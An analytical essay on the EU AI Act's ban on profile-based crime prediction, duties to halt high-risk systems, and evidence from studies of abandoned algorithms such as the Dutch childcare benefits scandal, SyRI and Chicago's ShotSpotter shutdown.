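The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list three conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. Someone must sell, introduce or use an AI system. The system must assess or predict the risk that a natural person will commit a criminal offense. And the prediction must rest solely on profiling that person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their reliability, behavior or movements. *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines do not bind the courts.

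The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence. According to the European Commission's *Recital 42*, this presumption requires that people be judged on their actual behavior. The recital lists nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that cannot justify a prediction by themselves.

Most of the argument about the ban's reach concerns the word "solely." A developer could try to avoid the ban by adding one input that is not a personal characteristic. The Commission says any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful" to take a tool outside the ban. It expects the ban to cover a police tool that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, car and marital status. It also thinks the ban is likely to cover a tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling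 or friend has a high score.

The article has an explicit exception for AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. The official must therefore have facts about an offense, and signing off on a score is not enough. In one of the Commission's examples, a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial may consult a risk assessment tool trained on criminal histories, age group, social behavior, income and employment.

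That example shows that legality can depend on the setting. A formula that uses age and income could be illegal when police run it on the whole population and legal when a judge runs it on someone accused of a serious crime. An auditor could not tell from the code alone whether its use was legal.

It is harder to tell whether the ban covers predictions based on criminal records. A past conviction is a verifiable fact, but it concerns an earlier crime, not the one the software predicts. The Commission accepts a tool that uses past offenses and conduct in prison to help decide on early release. It is less clear about police lists like the one in Los Angeles, where police gave people points for old arrests and then sent officers to their homes.

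The ban also covers only crimes, not administrative offenses, so a model like Amsterdam's, which looked for irregularities in benefit claims, would normally fall outside it. It covers companies when they do police work or have a legal duty to look for particular crimes, as banks do with money laundering, but not shops that profile customers to protect their own business. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and that the guidelines do not explain where police work ends and national security begins.

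### Maps instead of people

Place-based forecasting mostly falls outside the ban because it does not assess an individual. The European Commission gives the examples of software that scores districts for burglary or knife crime, and sensors that locate gunshots. If a system uses the crime rate of a street to score a person who lives there, it becomes person-based and the ban can apply.

A patrol map affects any one resident less than being named on a list does, which is a fair reason to regulate it more lightly. But researchers have worked out in most detail for this kind of tool how patrols produce the records that direct later patrols. The Act includes a duty to limit such feedback loops, but according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duty applies only to high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch, and the list of high-risk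 uses does not include planning patrols.

Three invented tools show where the lines run.

| Tool | Inputs | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident score | Age, address, debts, marital status and car of every adult in a city | Officers visit everyone with a high predicted risk of committing burglary | Banned |
| Release score | The person's offense, conduct in prison, treatment reports, age and work history | A probation officer who has studied the case advises on early release | High-risk |
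| Burglary map | Times and places of reported burglaries | Police decide which streets to patrol | Outside both categories |

The police could not exempt the resident score from the ban by having a sergeant approve each visit, because the sergeant would have no facts about a burglary. The release score would lose its protection from the ban if the officer stopped reading the files and just copied the result. The burglary map would become person-based if its developer used it to rank residents by name.

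Another reason to treat the two scores differently is that offending is rarer among residents than among released prisoners, which makes more of the resident score's flags wrong. Suppose each tool flags 60% of the people who will offend and wrongly flags 5% of those who will not, which is much more accurate than real tools are. If 1% of 100,000 adults will commit a burglary within a year, the resident score flags 600 people who will and 4,950 who will not, so 89% of the visits go to someone who would not have offended. If 40% of 1,000 prisoners will reoffend, the release score flags 240 who will and 30 who will not, so only 11% of its flags are wrong. Facts about a crime matter partly because they identify a group in which offending is common.

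### The argument for never building

If the ban exists to protect the presumption of innocence, better software does not remove the reason for it. Someone with a high resident score has not been accused of any act that they could deny or explain. Even if the score were perfectly calibrated, the police would still be treating that person as a suspect because of what similar people did.

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a more practical case in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They argue against using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing decisions about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important applications, and tested whether seven objections applied to each.

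One objection is that an accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision, because a model that predicts who will be shot does not predict whether a police visit will help. RAND's evaluation of the first version of Chicago's list found that people on it were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Another objection is that the data record something other than what officials care about, such as arrests instead of crimes. Developers also train models on people who differ from those the models will score, as when OxRec was trained on Swedish prisoners. And much of what happens in a person's life depends on events that no data set contains.

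The remaining three objections concern fairness and the effects of using a tool. Adjusting an algorithm cannot by itself remove differences in how well it works for different groups. Giving people a real chance to contest each decision uses up much of the time and money that automation was meant to save. Once people know how a score works, they change their behavior to suit it, which makes it less accurate, but keeping the method secret makes the score harder to challenge.

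Wang and colleagues found that the objections applied to all eight applications and that redesign would not easily remove them. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a tool is not harmful before anyone uses it. This is a strong presumption against building these tools, but a developer could in principle overcome it. Under the EU ban, showing that a tool is not harmful would not make it legal.

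Several of the objections also apply to human decision-makers. A judge cannot foresee a defendant's life either, and may know only about arrests. The objection that good predictions can still lead to bad decisions is the most persuasive for police lists, because it holds however accurate the list is. It is weaker for bail, where jailing someone prevents them from missing a court date, although detention also seriously harms that person.

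Amnesty International UK would go further than the EU and ban both tools that forecast crime by place and tools that assess individuals. Its 2025 report *Automated Racism* found that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive systems. Of these, 32 had used them to forecast crime by place and 11 to assess individuals. Amnesty argues that police records reflect years of discriminatory stops and searches, so software trained on them makes old discrimination look like neutral analysis.

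The AI Act does not bind British police, but the figures show that a similar ban would cover little of this practice. Amnesty's evidence is strong on how common the tools are and on the history of the data, but weaker on what the software adds, because it does not establish how many of the same stops would have happened without it. If police abandoned a map but kept sending officers to the same streets, they would satisfy the call for a ban without helping the residents.

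A member of the Dutch parliament cited Amnesty's report in his questions about the Crime Anticipation System. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), justice minister David van Weel agreed that the police should not use predictive systems that encourage racism. He said that using an algorithm becomes unlawful if it turns out to produce discriminatory results. This is a stop condition of a sort, but it only works if someone tests the results, and he did not say how large a difference between neighborhoods or groups would count as discriminatory.

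### Would people do better?

Banning predictive software does not stop people from making predictions. Recital 42 rules out judging people on *AI-predicted* behavior alone, but an officer who distrusts a man because of his address and car is making much the same prediction without a computer. The law also requires a forecast for some decisions.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three co-authors, is the best-known evidence that people forecast badly. It uses about 758,000 bail cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that from the defendant's record, current charge and age.

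Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 740 and detained about 260, and about 110 of those released missed a court date. In the simulation, choosing whom to detain by predicted risk cut failures to appear by up to 24.7%, or about 27 per 1,000 defendants, with the same number in jail. Alternatively, it cut the number in jail by up to 41.9%, or about 110 people, without increasing failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released failed to appear. The researchers also found that using the model could achieve gains while reducing racial disparities among those jailed.

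Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, so the headline figures are based on the assumption that they would have behaved like released people with similar records. To check this, the researchers used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 83 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 73. The researchers take the 83 released by the lenient judges, whose behavior they can see, and have the model pick the ten riskiest to detain. They then compare the remaining 73 with the 73 whom the stricter judges released. The model still did better than the stricter judges in this comparison.

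This is careful work, but it simulates software replacing the judge completely. It also treats any departure from the risk ranking as a mistake, although judges may have had other aims, such as keeping a parent at home.

Later studies suggest that both points matter. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia after judges began to see risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. One reason was that judges were lenient toward young defendants, whose scores were high. Many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy, so judges who appear to mispredict risk in these cases may be making a moral choice.

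Other evidence is less favorable to judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 paper by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examined bail decisions in which judges overruled an algorithm's recommendation. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information that the algorithm lacked.

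In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, the court randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw a risk score. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues report in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* that the score did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, and that letting the score decide alone would have made them worse. This contrasts with the New York results, perhaps partly because the Dane County score was a simple points system rather than a model trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases.

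Together, the studies suggest that a well-made model can rank defendants better than most judges do, but that giving judges a score has not reliably produced better results. All the studies concern people already arrested or convicted. The EU permits the use of such tools on these people under certain conditions, so the evidence does not count against its ban. Supporters of the resident score would need evidence about people whom nobody suspects of anything, which the bail research does not provide.

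### What each side would need to show

Supporters of a court tool would need a trial that randomly determines whether officials see the score when making real decisions. They would have to show that the tool reduces detention without increasing missed court dates or crimes, report results for each group, and run the trial long enough to see whether judges lose interest in the score. Such a trial is feasible. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, detecting a fall in missed court dates from 15% to 12% takes about 2,000 released defendants with the score and as many without it. Supporters of a police list would also have to show that the visits themselves help.

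Opponents who rely on the presumption of innocence do not need accuracy data, but they do need to explain why police may act on an officer's hunch when they may not act on a software prediction. The best answer is that police can apply a score to a whole city at once, and that a hunch is also a poor legal basis for a search. Opponents who rely on harm have a harder task, because they would have to measure both the tool and the procedure that would replace it, and show that even the best available version of the tool does more damage. Amnesty could strengthen its case considerably by comparing police stops in the same districts before and after a force gives up forecasting.

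### Duties to stop a permitted system

For high-risk systems, the Act relies on duties to halt or repair them. These duties fall on three parties: the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service; the deployer, which uses it; and the market surveillance authority, a national regulator. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the deployer's duty, and Osborne Clarke provides the amended text of the others.

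| Duty | Who must act | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Provider | Reason to consider that the system does not conform to the Act | Immediately |
| Suspend use and report | Deployer | Reason to consider that use according to the instructions may create a risk | Report "without undue delay"; no separate limit for suspension |
| Report a serious incident | Provider | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
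| Order correction, withdrawal or recall | Authority | An evaluation that finds non-compliance | Operator has at most 15 working days |
| Order removal of a risk from a compliant system | Authority | A finding that the system still endangers people or their rights | Set by the authority |

A missing document can trigger the provider's duty even when nobody has been hurt, because that duty depends on compliance. The deployer's duty depends instead on risk, which the Act defines using EU product safety law. Under that definition, a product presents a risk if it could do harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose and in normal use. For AI, that includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The definition sets no threshold for error rates, gaps between groups or the number of people injured.

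A "serious incident" is more specific and covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and any breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Such a breach need not be severe, so one clearly discriminatory decision could count. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate and correct the problem, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The report does not by itself shut the system down.

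The only quantities these rules specify are numbers of days and, for a "widespread infringement," numbers of countries. An infringement can count as widespread if it harms people in at least two member states other than the one where it began, so a thousand wrongful flags in one city would not meet that part of the definition.

The European authority can act against a harmful system even if the system complies with the rules. The US federal rule has a gap here, because a tool can have every required safeguard and still cause harm. The European authority can also re-examine a provider's claim that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, and the provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. US agencies decide whether their own systems are high-risk.

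The duties are also incomplete because Article 26 does not say what should replace a suspended system or when the deployer may switch it back on. It lets police withhold sensitive operational data from their reports, which could leave a provider unable to find the fault. The wording about "instructions" also makes it unclear whether the duty to suspend applies when harm arises because staff ignore the instructions. In that case, the deployer is breaking a different duty.

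A public body could set the missing threshold itself. Before first using most high-risk systems, it must assess their effects on fundamental rights and describe what it will do if the risks materialize. In that assessment, a probation service could say that it will suspend a score if more than 10% of the people in a sample turn out to be in the wrong category, and name the official who decides. The Act does not require this much detail, but the body must send the results of the assessment to the authority, which could ask for it.

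Measuring such a threshold for ethnic groups has been difficult partly because agencies lack the data or are not allowed to use it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment passed in July 2026, allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

### When the duties begin

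The same amendment postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime from profiles | February 2, 2025 |
| Penalties for breaking the ban | August 2, 2025 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including police and probation scores | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |
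| Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The rules on incident reports and withdrawal orders have formally applied since August 2, 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems mostly doesn't apply until December 2027, so the reporting duty covers few systems before then. The authorities can already use their powers against a banned system.

The last date in the table matters most for the tools that public bodies use today. If a probation service introduces a score in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the duty to suspend the score because of a risk appears not to apply until August 2030. If that duty had already applied to OxRec, the Dutch probation service would probably have had to stop using it when inspectors issued their warning in July 2025, about seven months earlier than it did. The ban gives older systems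 no such grace period.

The delay gives developers and regulators time to prepare, and rushed compliance can be superficial, but the delay harms people whom the systems misjudge in the meantime. The Commission now has until September 2027 to issue guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after launch. Under the original Act, binding rules on the contents of monitoring plans were due by February 2026. Those rules would have been a natural place to set common measures of harm.

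### Is a simple score AI?

The ban and the stop duties apply only to "AI systems," and Dutch lawyers and officials disagree about whether OxRec is one. OxRec is a formula with fixed weights, which a worker could apply with a calculator.

The Dutch justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, concluded that OxRec is a high-risk AI system. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction. In the inspectorate's view, OxRec does this because an algorithm learned its weights from data on Swedish prisoners whose later offenses were known. It decided that three tools for assessing sex offenders were not AI, because people had devised their scoring rules.

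Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues test this reasoning in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (2026), an article in a Dutch law journal. It does not matter that OxRec stopped learning before anyone used it, since most machine-learning systems also stop learning before use and the definition makes later adaptation optional. OxRec also does not fit the Commission's exemption for very simple predictions, such as guessing tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

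A better argument for excluding it is that people chose the inputs and the form of the equation, so the algorithm found only the weights. A neural network can learn from the data that, for example, young defendants with many convictions form a separate risk group. But Bijlsma and colleagues point out that a common type of spam filter also learns only weights within a fixed structure, yet computer scientists call it machine learning. The label seems to depend partly on who uses the method and why. Statisticians mainly use models to explain, while machine-learning researchers mainly use them to predict, as OxRec does.

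They also doubt the distinction between OxRec and the other three tools, since those tools also grew out of statistical research. The Act's exemption for rules written by people seems meant for software that sorts or filters a database. However, staff can fill in some risk scores on paper, and a paper form is not a machine-based system.

A broad reading could cover everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals, which is probably more than lawmakers intended. A narrow reading would leave out scores that can affect someone's liberty, which the Act expressly lists as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues leave the choice to the EU's Court of Justice. The broad reading seems better for criminal justice, because a wrong weight is no less dangerous to a defendant in a short formula than in a long one. The prospective Dutch regulator, the data protection authority, also leans toward the broad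 reading, and its chair has cited OxRec as an example of AI.

The ban's reach also depends on what counts as AI. In Los Angeles, people rather than an algorithm set the points for the police list. On the inspectorate's reasoning, a list like that might not be AI. Police could then lawfully profile people with a crude formula they had made up, while a formula tested on data would be illegal. Defining the banned practice by what officials do with a score would avoid this.

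It is not entirely certain that OxRec falls outside the ban either. Bijlsma and colleagues note that it would be a prohibited practice without human involvement, and the inspectorate doubted whether that involvement was always meaningful. The Commission was more optimistic in its guidelines, published about a year before the inspectorate's report on OxRec's faults. A footnote there cites OxRec as an example of systems that bring opportunities for law enforcement.

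### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no authority was publicly known to have fined anyone or ordered a system withdrawn under the ban on predicting crime from profiles. The inspectorate treated OxRec as high-risk rather than forbidden, so the pause in its use was not enforcement of the ban.

The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's introduction to the prohibitions. The same introduction describes enforcement as highly fragmented. Each country decides how far it will fine its own public authorities, so a police force may face a much smaller penalty than the company that sells to it. When Bijlsma and colleagues wrote in July 2026, the Dutch bill that would make the data protection authority responsible for high-risk systems had only recently gone to public consultation.

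The absence of cases could mean that police forces have given up such tools, that they never had them, or that nobody has looked. National authorities must report to the Commission every year on the use of prohibited practices and what they did about it, but the article that requires these reports does not require their publication. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority, but someone visited because of a secret score would first have to find out that the score exists.

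## What studies of many halted systems found

Researchers have studied dozens of halted systems to learn what usually leads to a stop. These studies provide good evidence of how campaigns against a system unfold and the reasons organizations give for ending it, but much less evidence of whether anyone was better off afterward.

### From discovery to death

The most detailed account comes from Johnson and colleagues, who studied 40 algorithms that their owners had abandoned or that critics wanted abandoned. They began with cases they knew from earlier research, read every incident posted before 2024 in three databases of AI harm, consulted campaigners and academics, and searched separately for cases outside the United States and Europe. They then chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documents to build a timeline, stopping when further cases revealed nothing new.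 By the time they wrote, use of 24 of the 40 algorithms had ended in at least one place.

They divide the process into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or drop out. Pittsburgh's crime forecasting program shows what they look like.

| Phase | What happens | In Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | People learn that a system exists or does harm | October 2018: a research paper reveals the program, 20 months after it began |
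| Diagnosis | Critics test the system or request documents about it | Students at Carnegie Mellon University file records requests |
| Dissemination | Critics publicize what they know | June 2020: online teach-ins and a petition with 3,600 signatures |
| Dialogue | The owner denies, ignores or accepts the criticism | June 2020: the city says the program has ended |
| Decision | The owner repairs, keeps or abandons the system, or a court or legislature ends it | September 2020: the city council votes for a permanent ban |
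| Death | The owner winds the system down, and people seek redress | The same vote rules out a restart |

The city had already paused the program in December 2019, so the petition may explain the ban but not the original halt.

The time from discovery to a stop ranged from hours to years. The US National Eating Disorders Association shut down its chatbot, Tessa, two days after an activist posted screenshots of it giving harmful dieting advice. But Tessa had been running for 15 months by then, so a quick reaction does not mean little harm was done. Oregon dropped a tool for screening child welfare calls two weeks after a critical news story and four years after the pilot began. Arkansas took three years to give up an algorithm that cut disabled people's home care hours, and did so only after a state court ruled against it. In Jordan, an algorithm that ranks families for cash assistance was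 still in use more than four years after its launch.

Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors behind these differences. Consumer products were halted sooner than systems that officials use on other people, because users at least know that the product exists. Early public notice, access for outside testers and press coverage all helped critics. Laws that ban a specific kind of tool worked faster than lawsuits under older laws. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours, plus more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement. Algorithms were harder to abandon when other procedures depended on them. The owner's reason for adopting the algorithm also mattered, since a state that adopts a tool to spend less on care may regard the cuts as a success.

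Most police and welfare tools have several of the features that slow a stop. Researchers identified these features through a close reading of 40 histories, but nobody has tested how much each one matters.

### Why 24 out of 40 is not a success rate

Johnson and colleagues do not present their cases as a representative sample, so the 60% figure does not show how often campaigns against harmful algorithms succeed. Suppose 1,000 systems do harm and their owners stop 100 of them, a true rate of 10%. If a stopped system has a 24% chance of entering the collection, because stops make news, and one still running has a 1.8% chance, the collection will contain about 24 stopped systems and 16 running ones, or 60% stopped. Johnson and colleagues also count a product as abandoned if one customer drops it, so they include PredPol even though other cities kept using it.

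The databases from which researchers draw their cases have the same problem. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, an incident reaches a public database only if someone detects the harm, recognizes that AI caused it and reports it, and the database picks up the report. If each of these four steps lets through 90% of incidents of some kind, 66% reach the database, but if each lets through half, only 6% do. An incident in which a chatbot insults an American customer easily passes all four, while one in which a benefit claimant never learns why investigators came to the door probably does not. The databases are therefore likely to miss many of the public systems that nobody has stopped.

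*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents in one of these databases. Only 48, or 5%, had a recorded response from the developer or user of the system, and a response could be as little as a public acknowledgment. Having an identifiable company to blame did not make a response more likely. Tentative evidence suggested that organizations harmed by AI got more substantial responses, such as a formal investigation, than individuals did. The figure is low partly because the database's editors only began tagging responses in 2023 and because a company can fix or withdraw a system without announcing it.

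### How often harm was the stated reason

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of halted automated systems in public services. During 2020, the researchers asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, canceled or banned. They then studied 12 in depth and interviewed 23 people.

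| Factor in the decision | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
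| Company withdrew the product | 3 |

The table has no row for harm itself. The closest is the government's own concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination, which was a factor in 13 cases (21%). Doubts about whether the system worked were a factor in about half of the cases.

The 21% probably understates the role of harm. When a system accuses the wrong people, officials can describe it as harmful or ineffective, and a government facing lawsuits may find it easier to admit that it was ineffective. For two years, Michigan used an automated system that wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud, and some of them lost their homes. Australia's "robodebt" system sent out thousands of incorrect debt notices over nearly four years. Redden and colleagues found that both systems kept running long after reviews, news reports and legal challenges had made the damage clear.

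Redden and colleagues find it hopeful that about half of the systems were stopped before full use. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, tested crime forecasting software for four years, invited an independent review and decided not to adopt it. But 18 of the 30 early stops were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, and some of the police forces concerned may already have used it. Excluding those 18, 31 of the remaining 43 systems (72%) were stopped only after agencies had put them into use.

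The sample probably also overstates how often lawsuits succeed. Of ten legal challenges, eight succeeded, one was still pending, and in one the agency gave up before a judge ruled. The sample includes only systems that stopped, so most lawsuits that failed to stop a system would be missing from it.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, show that the reasons researchers find for abandoning AI systems depend strongly on the source they use. They searched the 2,109 entries in a public repository of AI controversies and found 91 abandoned systems. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 projects that their organizations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned.

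| Source | Cases | Ethical or fairness concerns | Technical problems or doubts about effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redden and colleagues, public systems | 61 | 21% | 51% |
| Chappidi and Singh, public repository | 91 | 89% | 25–29% |
| Chappidi and Singh, practitioners | 17 | 18% | 82% |

(The range in the second row is there because Chappidi and Singh give two slightly different counts.)

The repository collects scandals, so ethical concerns naturally dominate there. Practitioners mostly described projects that ended quietly because the data were poor or the money ran out. Seventeen cases from volunteers are too few for exact percentages, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that harm explains most publicized stops and a much smaller share of all stops. Most of the practitioners also said their organization had no formal process for deciding whether to go ahead with a system,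 let alone a harm threshold.

### Two Dutch systems, one court ruling

In 2014 the Dutch government introduced SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined personal data from different government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud. Civil rights organizations challenged it, and in 2020 the District Court of The Hague found it unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*Applied and Filtered*, 2026). The organizations did not have to show how many people SyRI had wrongly flagged, because the court objected to the intrusion on privacy itself.

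*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to pick out childcare benefit claims for fraud checks. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. (The figure of nearly 35,000 in press reports counts parents, not families.) Families went bankrupt, and youth protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

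| | SyRI | Childcare benefits algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 2014–2020 | 2013–2019 |
| What ended it or exposed it | A lawsuit over the right to private life | Growing evidence of wrongful accusations, later confirmed by a parliamentary inquiry |
| Proof of harm to individuals | Not needed | Thousands of ruined families |
| Afterward | The government had to stop using it | Compensation that took years |

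*Beyond Explanation* (2026) codes benefits cases by outcome and marks both of these as "Achieved." The label is fair in that the government was eventually held to account, but by then the childcare families had already lost their money, and some had lost their children.

A harm threshold might not have helped the 26,000 families, because the tax authority believed they were guilty and its own count of wrongful accusations would have stayed close to zero. The threshold would have worked only if someone else had checked a sample of the files. With an accurate count, a limit of 100 wrongful accusations would have stopped the algorithm within two weeks, since 26,000 families spread evenly over six years is about 80 a week. The SyRI case avoided this problem because a judge could rule on the law without any count. But a court can also end a system that does little harm, and even this ruling took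 six years.

Stopping the algorithm would not have been enough either, since officials decided how much money to demand and refused to believe the parents. Frimpong cites 2021 government reports showing that fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation. This conflicts with Johnson and colleagues, who write that the government paid €30,000 to every falsely accused family. They also attribute thousands of false accusations to SyRI, a description that fits the childcare scandal much better.

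### What owners did about past decisions

Most owners of abandoned algorithms left the algorithms' past decisions in place, according to Johnson and colleagues. Companies did not reconsider the résumés their software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen child welfare cases. But after students protested in 2020, British exam boards took about a week to replace every grade set by an algorithm with one based on teachers' assessments. In Arkansas, three people who had lost home care shared a $460,000 settlement, while hundreds of others in the same position received nothing.

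Frimpong calls what remains after a system is withdrawn "AI debris." It includes old scores in case files, procedures built around the software, and staff who have lost the habit of judging for themselves. The idea is plausible, and Chicago's police left risk scores in their databases, but there is little evidence of how much such remnants matter. One of Frimpong's two examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon began developing in 2014 and later dropped because it marked down résumés containing the word "women's." Frimpong acknowledges that nobody outside Amazon knows whether the tool changed how the company's recruiters chose people afterward.

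### Chicago after the gunshot sensors

The most detailed before-and-after figures are for ShotSpotter, the gunshot detection system that the City of Chicago (2024) scheduled for shutdown on September 22 of that year. Its supporters warned that police would respond more slowly and that violence would rise.

The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares police beats (small patrol areas) with and without sensors. It measures how quickly police reached the most urgent emergencies, excluding gunshots.

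| Periods compared | Improvement in former sensor beats | Improvement in other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.2 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| First nine months of 2024 and of 2025 | 2.36 minutes | 1.10 minutes | 1.26 minutes |

Rob Vargas, the sociologist who leads the project, told WTTW News that ShotSpotter had sent officers on "wild goose chases" (*CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides*, 2026). On this view, officers had more time for other emergencies once the alerts stopped.

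*Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, from the system's maker, SoundThinking, disputes the analysis. The company has an obvious interest, but some of its objections are good. The six-month comparison is between a summer and a winter, and the beats with sensors have far more gun crime than the others. The company's monthly breakdown is more damaging to the analysis. In May and June 2024, police were 1.8 minutes slower in sensor beats than elsewhere, but the gap had disappeared by July and August, while the sensors were still on. The large advantage for former sensor beats appeared only in December. If false alerts had been delaying officers, the change should have come in late September.

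Contrary to SoundThinking's claim, the project did make a year-on-year comparison. That comparison removes seasonal effects and still leaves a difference of 1.26 minutes. It does not account for differences between the beats, and City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* adds that the city records response times unreliably. The shutdown probably did not noticeably slow responses to other emergencies, but whether it sped them up is unclear.

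Violent crime fell by 11.3% and homicides by 32.1% in former sensor beats between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period of 2025, rather than surging as predicted. These figures do not show that the shutdown reduced violence, because the falls were almost identical in crime hot spots, many of which were probably in the same beats. Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* describes earlier research that found little effect on gun violence while the sensors were on, so there was little reason to expect much change when they were turned off.

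The shutdown could still have led to more deaths. SoundThinking cites an estimate by the University of Chicago Crime Lab, a separate group, that gunshot victims were about four percentage points less likely to die in districts with sensors. With 2,124 shootings in those districts in 2023, that difference would mean about 85 lives saved a year. The researchers put the chance that the technology saves lives on this scale at only about three in four. A study in Camden, New Jersey, also found that getting medical help to victims faster did not change how many died. Researchers could test the estimate by checking whether a larger share of Chicago's gunshot victims has died since September 2024. The fall in homicides does not settle this, because there may have been fewer shootings.

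The analysis also leaves out the harm that prompted Mayor Brandon Johnson to end the program. He said ShotSpotter led to overpolicing in Black and Latino neighborhoods, and the city later agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a lawsuit alleging that police used alerts as a pretext to stop and search people nearby. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of stops and searches in those neighborhoods before and after the shutdown.

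Chicago had not replaced the system by June 2026, which frustrated some council members, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). The city requires any new system to cover all of Chicago and report incidents within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy, which amounts to a pre-deployment gate. It is unclear whether any product can meet these terms.

### Bans, fewer solved crimes and reversals

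Facial recognition bans provide some evidence of the downsides of stopping a system. Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, found that police solved a significantly smaller share of crimes after full bans, and that the drop was similar across racial groups and for men and women. They argue that this similarity challenges the view that the technology is biased. Their estimate of the drop deserves attention, but their inference about bias is weak because the share of crimes solved does not measure how many innocent people police questioned or arrested. A tool could help police solve crimes equally across these groups and still produce most of its false matches among Black women.

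*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) studies the effects of adopting the technology rather than halting it, using the different dates at which 268 cities adopted it between 1997 and 2020. It reports that adoption reduced homicide and other serious violence without increasing racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. If that is right, a ban could be expected to reduce safety somewhat. But cities that buy such technology early may also be improving their police in other ways, and the study does not count wrongful arrests.

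Several bans on police use of facial recognition did not last. Virginia dropped its ban on local police use in July 2022, a year after approving it, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) reported that the New Orleans city council let police use the technology again that month, under new restrictions and in response to a high murder rate. Its publisher, the Security Industry Association, represents companies that sell the technology. Biometric Update has reported that some police forces kept using facial recognition after their cities restricted it.

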